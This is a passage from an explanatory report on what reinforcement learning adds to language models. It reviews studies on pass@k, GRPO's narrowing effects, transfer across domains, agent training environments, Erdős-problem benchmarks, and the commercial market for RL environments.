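Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 23% chance of producing the right one at least once in 256 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such questions on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and for 5 of 6 on AIME 2024. These samples are small, but the curves also crossed in programming, where it's nearly impossible to pass all the unit tests by luck.

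A harder problem is that no finite number of attempts can distinguish "never" from "very rarely". A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts. If RL then raises its success rate to 50%, this looks like a new ability under pass@256, although the model already had it in a weak form. A base model also gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with enough attempts any solution would count as "already in the base model". Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that they found the solutions within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. That is reasonable, but it limits their conclusion to what is practical to sample, rather than what the model contains.

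It also matters how rare the correct solutions were before RL. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but these solutions weren't rare, since a single random attempt was already right 23.5% of the time. The model was marked wrong only because the test used its single most likely continuation.

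A model's user usually sees one answer and can't pick the correct one out of 256. For them, a rise in single-attempt accuracy from 1% to 90% is as good as a new ability, whether or not researchers call it one. Researchers can use pass@k at large k to identify which problems RL could still improve, because GRPO will rarely get a correct answer to reinforce on a problem with no successes in hundreds of attempts.

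### ProRL and the later studies

Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA replied that earlier RL runs had been too short. Their method, Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL), trained for many more steps. In *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, NVIDIA says this could expand the range of problems a model can solve, but acknowledges that after thousands of steps the gains shrank, and performance then stagnated or began to degrade. This is the company's description of its own method, and the choice of tasks matters a lot. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) note in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that ProRL succeeded on synthetic reasoning tasks where the base models were weak, while Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers well.

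Later studies mostly find that RL both expands and narrows the set of problems a model can solve, but they disagree about the balance. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, counted the questions on which a model gained or lost a correct solution, and found more losses than gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a model couldn't solve in 256 attempts before training. Some became solvable under ordinary RL, but as training went on, the model increasingly lost others. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports nearly the opposite timing, with a possible narrowing early in training and a real expansion later. The length of training evidently isn't enough to predict whether gains or losses will be larger.

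#### How RL loses solutions

Part of the loss comes from the way GRPO samples. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 20% of the time and by a rare one 2% of the time. According to a formula derived by Plyusov and colleagues, 71% of groups of eight attempts contain both correct and wrong attempts but no example of the rare method. In those groups, GRPO reinforces only the common method. Because the probabilities of all possible attempts add up to 1, the rare method tends to become rarer. Medium-sized groups can do the most damage. The figure is 31% for groups of two, because in many of them both attempts are correct or both are wrong, which gives no signal, and 52% for groups of 32, because more of them include the rare method.

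A small change to the algorithm gives less weight to problems that the model already solves often. With groups of eight, this change raised average pass@256 in mathematics from ordinary GRPO's 64.1% to 70.3%, without extra computation. At least some of the narrowing is therefore a side effect of a particular algorithm, not of RL itself.

#### How RL can produce something new

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can also gain an ability by getting better at the steps involved. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It completes the whole task about 6 times in a million, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If practice on easier tasks raises each step to 90%, the model completes the whole task 35% of the time. That would count as a new ability on any practical test, even though none of the steps is new.

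It is less clear whether a model can learn to combine steps through RL alone. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on problems where each part uses the previous part's result. RL improved performance on problems with three to five parts if supervised fine-tuning had included two-part problems. Otherwise, RL gave no improvement, even though the model had the individual skills. The paper notes that an earlier study found the reverse. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found a similar result with chains of four string operations. RL alone stayed below 3% accuracy. A supervised warm-up on combined operations brought accuracy to about 40% or 48%, depending on the set of operations. RL then raised it to about 50% or 61%, with half as much training in total.

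Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found more generalisation in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. After RL, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had practised with, and problems whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones such as a − (b × (c + d)), and continued to have trouble with expressions nested on the right. A pass@k score would not have revealed this pattern, because it only measures whether answers are correct.

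If RL is held back by a lack of successful attempts to learn from, adding a few solutions from a stronger model should help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* on five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what each model could do, then picked ten problems that the model solved only after many attempts and ten that it had just failed to solve. A stronger model wrote solutions to these problems, and the weaker model trained on the solutions before ordinary GRPO. They repeated this process for a total of three rounds. Compared with the base models, ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the new procedure raised it by 9.8 points. Because the stronger model's solutions provided new information, this doesn't show that RL alone expands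 the range of problems a model can solve, but it does show that a little outside help may be enough.

### A controlled study of all the training stages

In most of these experiments, nobody knows exactly what the model saw in pretraining, so a skill that seems new may have been learned there. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by training models of 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems. A program generated a network of quantities that depend on one another and wrote it out as a story about, for example, animals in a zoo or schools in a city. The researchers measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations needed to reach the answer. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which largely prevents lucky guesses from counting as correct.

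They pretrained the model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. With 128 attempts at each problem, it could solve nearly all such problems, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. They applied GRPO to 200,000 samples from one range of difficulty at a time and compared the results.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128. On harder problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42 points when the practice problems had 11 to 14 operations, a range the paper calls the model's "edge of competence". These gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were harder than any in either training stage. RL on problems that were too easy or too hard didn't reliably have this effect.

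Zhang and colleagues say that this reconciles the two sides of the dispute, since RL can add abilities where pretraining left room for them and where the practice problems are hard but within the model's reach. But it reconciles them only in part. The model already solved nearly all the familiar problems with 128 attempts, so RL could barely raise pass@128 there. That can explain why other studies saw no gain on familiar tasks, but explaining the 9-point loss that Yue and colleagues saw requires something like the sampling effect described above.

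#### How much earlier exposure RL needs

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used problems set in two kinds of story, A and B. The pretraining data contained A problems of every difficulty, but only the simplest B problems, which had two operations. They varied how common the B problems were in the pretraining data, then trained the model with RL on equal amounts of A and B at all difficulties.

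When B made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the model practised on 100,000 samples set in B during RL and still didn't learn to solve them, presumably because it succeeded too rarely to start improving. A model can therefore do badly on a request at the centre of its RL data. When B made up 1% of pretraining, the model learned to solve B problems with as many as 20 operations, with gains of up to 60 points in pass@128. Zhang and colleagues call this "transfer", but half of the RL problems were set in B, so it isn't transfer to tasks that training left out.

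The 1% figure isn't a general threshold. In a pretraining set of 10 billion tokens, 1% is about 100 million tokens, which is a lot of training data for two-step sums. In DataAlchemy, about 15 examples in 100,000 were enough when the researchers fine-tuned the model on them directly.

#### Mid-training

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and RL. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from a narrower set of data that is closer to the tasks it will practise in RL. Zhang and colleagues compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL. On the hardest problems, combining the two stages scored 10.8 points higher than RL alone. Using 20% of the compute for RL and the rest for mid-training worked best on problems just beyond the pretraining range, while a larger share of RL worked better on the hardest problems.

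The mid-training data are another hidden dataset that an outsider would need to know about. Two models could go through identical RL and gain very different amounts from it because only one had the right mid-training.

### Does RL only sharpen what pretraining put there?

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, answer yes, with a proof and a set of experiments. In the proof, RL maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. If the base model answers a given prompt correctly with probability Q, the best possible result is a success rate of

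aQ / (1 − Q + aQ), where a = e^(1/β).

With a = 100, for example, a success rate of 1% can rise to 50%, but 0.01% can rise only to 1%, and 0% stays at 0%.

The formula is correct, but it rules out less than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues used a penalty of β = 0.001, which sets *a* = e^1000, a number with 435 digits. Yue and colleagues dropped the penalty when they compared RL algorithms. With values like these, the formula lets almost any success rate above zero rise to nearly 100%, and language models don't give any answer a probability of exactly zero. In practice, the obstacle is that the model has to produce a correct attempt during training before GRPO can reinforce it. The formula also treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't account for what the model learns on one problem and uses on another.

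The experiments are more informative. Ni and colleagues trained models of about 45 million parameters from scratch to apply two operations, much like those in DataAlchemy, to short strings. They used 67 million examples for pretraining, then 2,000 for supervised fine-tuning and 1,000 for GRPO, and varied how much of the test task the pretraining data included. The table gives the share of exactly correct outputs when the pretraining data included none of the test task, and the largest gain they report when it included some.

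| What was new in the test | No exposure in pretraining, after GRPO | Largest gain with some exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps instead of one or two | 0% | 39 points |
| Seven characters instead of five or six | 0% | 21 points |
| A second alphabet with the same rules | 0% | 30 points |
| Both operations combined | 0% | 10 points |

The gain was smallest for combining the operations because the model had little room to improve. It was right 75% of the time before GRPO, even when only 2.5% of the pretraining examples combined the two. The second alphabet was harder, and even a larger model with 500 million parameters gained nothing without earlier exposure to it.

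One result doesn't fit the conclusion. Models pretrained on only two-step and three-step problems scored 0% on one-step problems, like the DataAlchemy models that failed on shorter tasks than they had practised, but GRPO on one-step problems raised their score by 6 points. Ni and colleagues explain that a single step is part of every longer solution, so the models had seen it in another form. That is probably right, but it means that the 0% score before RL didn't show what RL could achieve. RL also used only 1,000 examples, compared with 200,000 samples in the study by Zhang and colleagues, so the zeros in the table are weak evidence of what a long training run could do.

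Ni and colleagues also applied GRPO to real models, and the gains varied widely by model and task. Qwen2.5-7B improved by 31.2 points on a mathematics benchmark but only 5.2 on PharmDB, a benchmark about drugs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by only 1.4 points in mathematics but 16.7 on PharmDB. Ni and colleagues attribute this to how well each task fits what the model learned in pretraining. The explanation is plausible, especially since some models improve at mathematics even when the rewards are spurious. But neither model's full pretraining data are public, so the researchers couldn't check it the way they could with their own small models.

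## Do the gains from reinforcement learning carry over to tasks it did not include?

Developers can build environments for only a small part of what users ask. How well a model handles the rest depends partly on transfer, which occurs when training on some tasks improves performance on tasks the model was not trained on. Two prominent AI researchers have given very different accounts of how much transfer to expect.

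### Practised tasks or general skill?

One view is that a model's abilities stay close to the tasks it was trained on, so developers have to fill the gaps one by one. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Safe Superintelligence, comes close to this view in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). He imagines two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever says models are like the first student because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

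Sutskever also suspects that developers take ideas for RL environments from the benchmarks they want to do well on, perhaps without meaning to. He believes models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and says the two together could explain why models do so well on tests and then make basic mistakes in ordinary use. His explanation is based partly on what he hears about other companies. He thinks the field needs new research into how models learn, and doesn't recommend adding environments forever.

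Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects RL on enough varied tasks to produce general skill. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (February 2026), he compares RL to the early history of pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of text (fan fiction, as he recalls) and didn't generalise well to other kinds. Generalisation began to appear with GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the web. Amodei thinks RL is following the same path, from mathematics competitions to code and now to many other tasks. When Patel asked why companies teach models to use particular programs such as Slack, he answered that Anthropic builds RL environments "because we want to generalize", not to cover each skill.

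Amodei says that models already generalise substantially from tasks that a program can check to tasks that it can't, but he accepts that this generalisation may never be complete. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* mostly agrees with him but adds that models often do "less well" outside the training distribution. Sutskever's and Amodei's accounts are partly compatible, since Sutskever is describing today's models and Amodei is mostly describing what broader training will do. To find out how much carries over, researchers have trained models on one subject and tested them on others.

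### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model with 14 billion parameters, and trained copies of it on the same set of mathematics problems. One copy went through RL with GRPO and received a reward for each correct final answer. Another went through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitated correct solutions, with the reasoning written out, by a larger model. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

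| Benchmark | Subject | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Medicine | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

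The RL copy scored higher than the base model on all eight benchmarks outside mathematics, although the gain on IFEval was only 0.8 points. The supervised copy improved almost as much on MATH500 but got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference among more than 20 openly available reasoning models. For most of the models that were good at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other subjects, but they carried over better for the models trained with RL.

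#### The transferability index

To compare models, Huan and colleagues calculate a "transferability index". For each benchmark, the relative gain is (new score − old score) / old score. The index is

100 × (average relative gain on other benchmarks) / (average relative gain in mathematics).

The RL copy's index was 79.6 on the "other reasoning" benchmarks, which cover programming, science, planning and medicine. Most of that comes from ACPBench, where a rise of 55 points was a relative gain of over 500% because the starting score was low. Without ACPBench, the index would be about 15. On the "non-reasoning" benchmarks, the index was 29.3, and it would be about 5 without CoQA.

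A small gain in mathematics also inflates the index, because that gain is the denominator. The highest value in the experiment, 741.5, came from another supervised copy, which imitated short solutions. That copy got worse at both programming and medicine, but it had improved so little in mathematics that its gain on ACPBench produced a very large ratio.

The ACPBench gain may have little to do with planning. All three trained copies rose to between 65% and 70%, including the two that got worse on several other tasks. Perhaps the base model often failed to give its answer in a form the test could score, and almost any training on questions and answers fixed this. The 11-point gain in programming is better evidence of transfer, since neither supervised copy shared it.

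#### Learning from one's own attempts

Supervised fine-tuning and RL differ in more than one way, so this comparison doesn't show what preserved the other skills. The later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, concludes from further experiments that preserving them depends on whether the model trains on text it wrote itself, which is called on-policy training. RL always does this, at least approximately, but supervised training can too, and the paper reports that the benefit of on-policy training doesn't depend on which method is used.

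A plausible reason is that a model's own attempts are already likely under its current weights, so reinforcing some of them requires only small changes. Imitating another model's text can require broader changes, including to behavior unrelated to mathematics. Consistent with this, Huan and colleagues found that RL shifted the model's token probabilities less than supervised training did.

The paper's measurements of the model's internal activity support this less clearly. On mathematics, the average shift was 8.5 for the RL copy and 19.2 for the supervised copy in the table. On the non-reasoning tasks, the shifts were nearly the same, 36.9 and 38.2, even though the RL copy scored 53.2% on average and the supervised copy only 21.1%. The measure therefore didn't detect what damaged the supervised copy's other skills.

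### Models that have already learned to reason

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, were less optimistic about RL. They began with an observational study of 18 open models whose RL data are public, comparing each with its earlier version on 16 benchmarks. These covered mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which includes law, finance and medicine. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points in the domains covered by a model's RL data and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

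Results varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the domain used for their reinforcement learning. Among the Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder models, which were trained on code, the version with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points in code and lost 23 elsewhere, while the version with 14 billion gained about 25 points in code and 24 elsewhere. The medians across all 18 models are a gain of 1.7 points in the training domain and a loss of 2.5 elsewhere, so the overall pattern doesn't depend only on a few extreme cases.

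Some of the scores are too low to be useful for judging reasoning. Fino1-8B, a model trained on finance, fell from 3.26% to 1.28% on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions answered with yes, no or maybe. Guessing would score about 33%, so both versions must have been failing for some reason other than poor reasoning, most likely because they didn't give their answers in the expected form.

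#### Three copies of one model

Because the 18 models differ in many ways besides their RL data, Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and trained three copies of it with GRPO, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain.

The copy trained on mathematics improved by 3.13 points in mathematics and also got better at code, but its average outside mathematics fell by 1.81 points. Both this copy and the one trained on code got worse on the knowledge benchmarks. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over between domains with similar patterns of reasoning. Mathematics and code both involve reasoning in definite steps, while a legal question may require interpreting a long document and weighing conflicting evidence.

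The third copy doesn't fit this explanation very well. It was trained on knowledge questions, then got better at mathematics and worse on the knowledge benchmarks. Hu and colleagues suggest that the looser kind of reasoning includes the stricter kind. This could explain the gain in mathematics, but not the loss in the domain the model was trained on. They also say that knowledge-intensive tasks differ a lot from one another, which seems a more likely reason for the loss. "Knowledge" may be too broad a category for measuring distance, because a question in the training set and a question in LegalBench can both count as knowledge questions yet have almost nothing in common.

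### Changing the tasks and the grader separately

The controlled experiments of Huan and Hu used graders that checked for correct answers. Many requests have no single correct answer, and developers often train for these with a reward model, which has learned from human preferences to score a whole response. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the tasks and the grader separately to see which causes transfer.

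The experiment used copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each trained on 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from the web (mostly on science and technology) or open-ended chat. Answers to the mathematics and web questions were graded either by a verifier, which compares the final answer with a known one, or by a reward model, which scores the response without a known answer. Chat responses were always graded by the reward model. HumanEval tests programming, and AlpacaEval uses another language model to judge open-ended responses.

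| Prompts | Grader | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

The subject of the reinforcement learning made little difference to performance in mathematics and programming. Training on chat raised the MATH500 score about as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics raised the HumanEval score by 24 points, although the prompts included almost no programming. But training on mathematics helped more than training on chat with the hardest competition problems. On the AIME, the copy trained on mathematics with a verifier scored 14.3%, against 11.7%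 for the copy trained on chat and 7.7% for the base model.

A strict version of the "practised tasks" view can't explain these results, but they don't show that RL taught a general skill. After RL on only 1,000 chat prompts, the model's score rose to 76.4% on MATH500 and 83.5% on HumanEval. It's hard to see how so little chat could teach a model much mathematics or programming. More likely, almost any reasonable RL makes the base model more reliable at what it can already do, as in the study by Yue and colleagues.

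Some of the gain in programming may not reflect better programming ability. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base scored only 32.9% on HumanEval before RL, compared with 58.5% for the smaller model, and then reached 87.2% after RL on mathematics. The larger model was probably not the worse programmer, so its first score probably understated its ability. Yin and colleagues checked for this problem in mathematics. Only 1.8% of the smaller base model's answers on MATH500 had correct reasoning in the wrong format, and reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%, so most of the gain there was real.

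On GPQA-Diamond, however, the copy trained on mathematics with a verifier stayed at the base model's 43.4%, and the copy trained on web questions with a verifier dropped to 38.9%, even though most of the web questions were about science and technology.

#### The grader is part of the distance

In open-ended chat, by contrast, practising mathematics with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval score by 26 points, a little under half of the 57 points gained by practising chat. This gives some support to Amodei's claim that skill carries over from tasks a program can check to tasks it can't, and to his caveat that it may not carry over fully.

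Replacing the verifier with a reward model, while keeping the same 5,000 web questions, raised the score from 35.1% to 47.8%. General-Reasoner-4B, also built on Qwen3-4B-Base, scored only 30.3% despite training with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions. Two models can therefore train on the same tasks and learn different things, because their graders reward different qualities. Judging how far a request is from a model's RL data requires knowing the graders as well as the tasks.

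The AlpacaEval scores depend on the judge. When Yin and colleagues switched to Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the mathematics copy's score fell from 29.9% to 8.9% and the chat copy's fell from 61.2% to 21.9%, though the chat copy still scored far higher.

### Why these studies seem to disagree

All three studies found that training on mathematics improves programming. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from how the studies group their tests. Huan and Yin both count a gain in programming as transfer to another domain. Hu and colleagues do too when they discuss code separately, but their headline figure for the copy trained on mathematics averages code with law, finance and medicine, and shows an overall loss despite the gain in code.

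The model each experiment started from makes an even larger difference. Huan and Yin started from base models, which had a lot to gain from any training that made them answer questions properly. Hu and colleagues started their main experiment from a model that already wrote out long chains of reasoning, so it had already made most of the easy gains. RL on mathematics raised the average mathematics score by 26 points in Huan's experiment and by only 3 in Hu's. Huan's and Yin's experiments are the better guide to what RL as a whole does for a base model. Hu's is closer to what a developer does when adding one more domain to a model that has already had a lot of training, though its 1.5-billion-parameter model may not behave like a much larger one.

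People also use "transfer" for different results. A rise in the IFEval score from 69.2% to 70.0% eases the fear that RL would damage other skills, but it is almost no gain in general skill. RL looks good in Huan and colleagues' comparison because supervised training cut the same score to 42.3%. Hu and colleagues often compare gains in the practised domain with gains elsewhere. When they repeated the mathematics experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 elsewhere, a small but statistically significant improvement. They count this as another case of weak generalisation because the gap of about 5 points was the same as before, but a user would care more that the model had improved on tasks it hadn't practised.

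### Agents trained in many environments

None of these experiments tests Amodei's prediction directly, because it is about RL on a wide range of tasks. The closest evidence comes from agents, models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. Developers can now generate large numbers of artificial environments for agents.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on one of DeepSeek's later models, describes such an experiment. DeepSeek started with the model after supervised fine-tuning and trained it with RL only on synthetic agent tasks, with thinking switched off. The model improved substantially on Tau2Bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, three tool-use benchmarks that were not copied in the synthetic tasks. Nothing else changed between the two versions, so it's reasonable to credit the RL with the improvement.

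In the same report, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a version whose RL took place only in search and code environments, solved 12% of the synthetic tasks. This may mean that practice in search and code doesn't carry over well to other tools, but the tasks were hard for every model, and the best closed commercial model solved 62%.

*Agent World Model* (2026) increased the number of environments to 1,000. Each one represents an everyday situation and gives the agent a set of tools that work on a database. Ordinary code determines what each tool does, so the same action has consistent effects, and a grader can check the database to see whether the agent completed the task. After RL in these environments alone, agents showed what the paper calls "strong out-of-distribution generalization" on three benchmarks.

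"Out-of-distribution" here means that the training environments weren't built for those benchmarks. Training and testing still involved the same general kind of work, using software tools over several steps. The result is useful to a company whose internal software no model developer has seen, because its tools may work much like the ones in training. We can't tell from it whether the training would help with a legal argument or a novel.

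*QUEST* (2026) used only synthetic tasks to train research agents, which search for information and write reports with citations. Its largest model, with 35 billion parameters, did better overall on eight benchmarks than other recent open-weight agents. But its training combined mid-training, supervised fine-tuning and RL, so we can't tell from the final scores how much RL contributed.

A proper test of Amodei's view would give several models the same total amount of reinforcement learning, spread over 10 kinds of environment for one model, 100 for another and 1,000 for a third, and then test them all on kinds that none of them had trained on. If he is right, scores should keep rising as the number of kinds increases. Comparing a model before and after training on one large collection doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of more training.

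### A guarantee for new tasks

Mathematics can provide a guarantee for some unseen tasks. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derive a lower limit on how well a model will do on new prompts from the distribution it practised on. For a reward between 0 and 1, and with many attempts sampled per prompt, their result is roughly

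success on new prompts ≥ success on training prompts − √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m).

Here m is the number of training prompts, δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails, and C is the number of bits needed to write down how RL changed the weights. The term with C lowers the guarantee to account for the model having been fitted to the training examples, which the theorem by Zhao and colleagues does not do. With 10,000 prompts, δ = 0.05 and a change that fits into 100 bits, the guaranteed score is about 6 points below the training score. If the change takes a million bits, the formula subtracts almost 600 points from the training score, so it guarantees nothing.

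Zhu and colleagues therefore compress the changes heavily. In four domains, including mathematics and programming, their guarantees came within 6 to 11% of the trained models' measured accuracy. This supports the idea that RL can teach more than the answers to the training problems.

To extend the guarantee to a different distribution, Zhu and colleagues need a sample of tasks from that distribution and a way to score the answers. The limit then depends on how well the model does on the sample and how large the sample is. With 1,000 tasks and the same δ, a standard calculation gives a margin of about 4 points. The formula no longer includes the original training data, so the guarantee comes from testing the model on the new tasks rather than from a theory of transfer.

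### New problems and new kinds of problem

Sometimes a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before. In one sense, this proves that it can go beyond its training data.

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turned 68 of them into a benchmark. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks the problems, chose the 68 for their difficulty and mathematical interest from 652 that were open in August 2026. To solve one, an AI system has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each system gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

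Claims that a model has solved an open problem need careful checking. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had instead found existing papers that Bloom didn't know about, and Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation".

The new benchmark has a better safeguard against this, although it can't rule out another forgotten paper. Epoch AI (2026), the research organisation behind it, lists 17 of the problems as solved since it selected them, with or without AI. According to the dates developers publish, the training data of every model it had tested as of 29 October 2026 ended before the first of those solutions. A model that solved one of these problems almost certainly hadn't memorised the solution.

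But these are new problems in a familiar field. Developers train models heavily on mathematics, and a model may have seen or practised thousands of proofs that use the methods a new problem needs. An original proof is good evidence that a model can combine or extend those methods rather than only repeat stored answers. It doesn't help much in predicting how the model would do on a kind of work unlike any in its training.

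The failures are no better as evidence about distance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers are already known. The same model solves only 3% of the Erdős problems. Both sets are mathematics, so subject matter can't explain the difference. Human mathematicians had also failed to solve the Erdős problems, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* points out that requiring proofs in Lean makes the task harder still. The model could therefore have failed because the problems were too difficult, even if they were close to what it had practised.

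A test of whether the gains transfer to a new kind of problem needs tasks that people find manageable but that the model's developer left out of training. Outsiders usually don't know which tasks the developer of a commercial model left out.

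## What is publicly known about the data used in reinforcement learning?

Outsiders can roughly guess what data a model was pretrained on, because much of it comes from the public web. OpenAI and Anthropic both name Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, as a source. Anyone can download it and count how often a word or a kind of puzzle occurs. The guess is rough because developers filter the pages and add other material. Most also don't say which edition of Common Crawl they used, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin.

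Reinforcement learning has no equivalent archive. Developers write the tasks, generate them with other models or buy them from suppliers, and they keep most of them private. Because they choose tasks largely for commercial value, an outsider can guess the general areas. For example, a leading developer very likely trains its models to use spreadsheets, but it's much harder to guess which spreadsheet tasks it included and how many of each.

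A list of the prompts would not include the graders, which also affect what a model learns, as the experiment by Yin and colleagues showed. For example, two developers might give their models the same bug to fix, but one might use a grader that only runs unit tests, while the other's grader might also take off points for long, messy code.

### How developers get their environments

The most detailed public account of this market is an FAQ by Barber and Denain, which Epoch AI published in early 2026. They interviewed 18 people at suppliers and AI developers and quote them anonymously, so readers can't check the individual figures, although several interviewees gave similar ones.

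A typical product is a working copy of a familiar website or program. For example, a supplier might build a copy of Airbnb with realistic listings and ask the model to find the cheapest two-bedroom place in a city on certain dates. The grader checks the final answer. In a copy of Excel, the model might have to make a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one task.

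Some environments imitate a whole workplace. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, head of the supplier Mercor, presents a legal environment that his company built with lawyers from top firms. He divides an environment into worlds, apps and tasks.

Mercor and its competitors Surge, Handshake and Turing used to sell mainly data labelled by people, and now sell environments too. Many startups sell only environments. AI developers also build their own, partly to avoid paying a supplier's margin and partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Software companies may help with environments for their own products. Barber and Denain think this is likely in partnerships such as Anthropic's with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, but they don't know the details.

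These are some of the prices in the FAQ:

| Item | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. For comparison, the startup Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during RL, so a cheap but badly made task can waste more money than it saves.

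In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. If all of it went on tasks sold without exclusive rights, at $200 to $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. This is only a rough estimate, since the report was about a plan and part of the money would go on the environments themselves.

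#### What suppliers know, and what they don't

The first environments were mostly for mathematics and code. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected the fastest growth in office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, and in longer tasks that involve several programs. One said demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking. Another said they are easy to make, but training on them carries over less well to other abilities.

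Even suppliers often don't know how developers use their products. A developer can use an environment for RL, as a test, or to produce successful attempts for another model to imitate. One founder said it would be hard to tell how much of his customers' use was RL. A complete list of suppliers' sales would therefore not reveal a model's RL data.

The tasks in use also change as the model improves. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at a new task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, since RL needs some successes to start from. A developer might drop a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. Two models could therefore start with the same collection of tasks but train on different parts of it, because one was better to begin with.

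An environment's name also doesn't show how close it is to the real product. One researcher complained that many suppliers use AI to build buggy copies of websites that aren't useful for training. A model might have trained on hundreds of tasks in a copy of Slack and still be poorly prepared for the real program.

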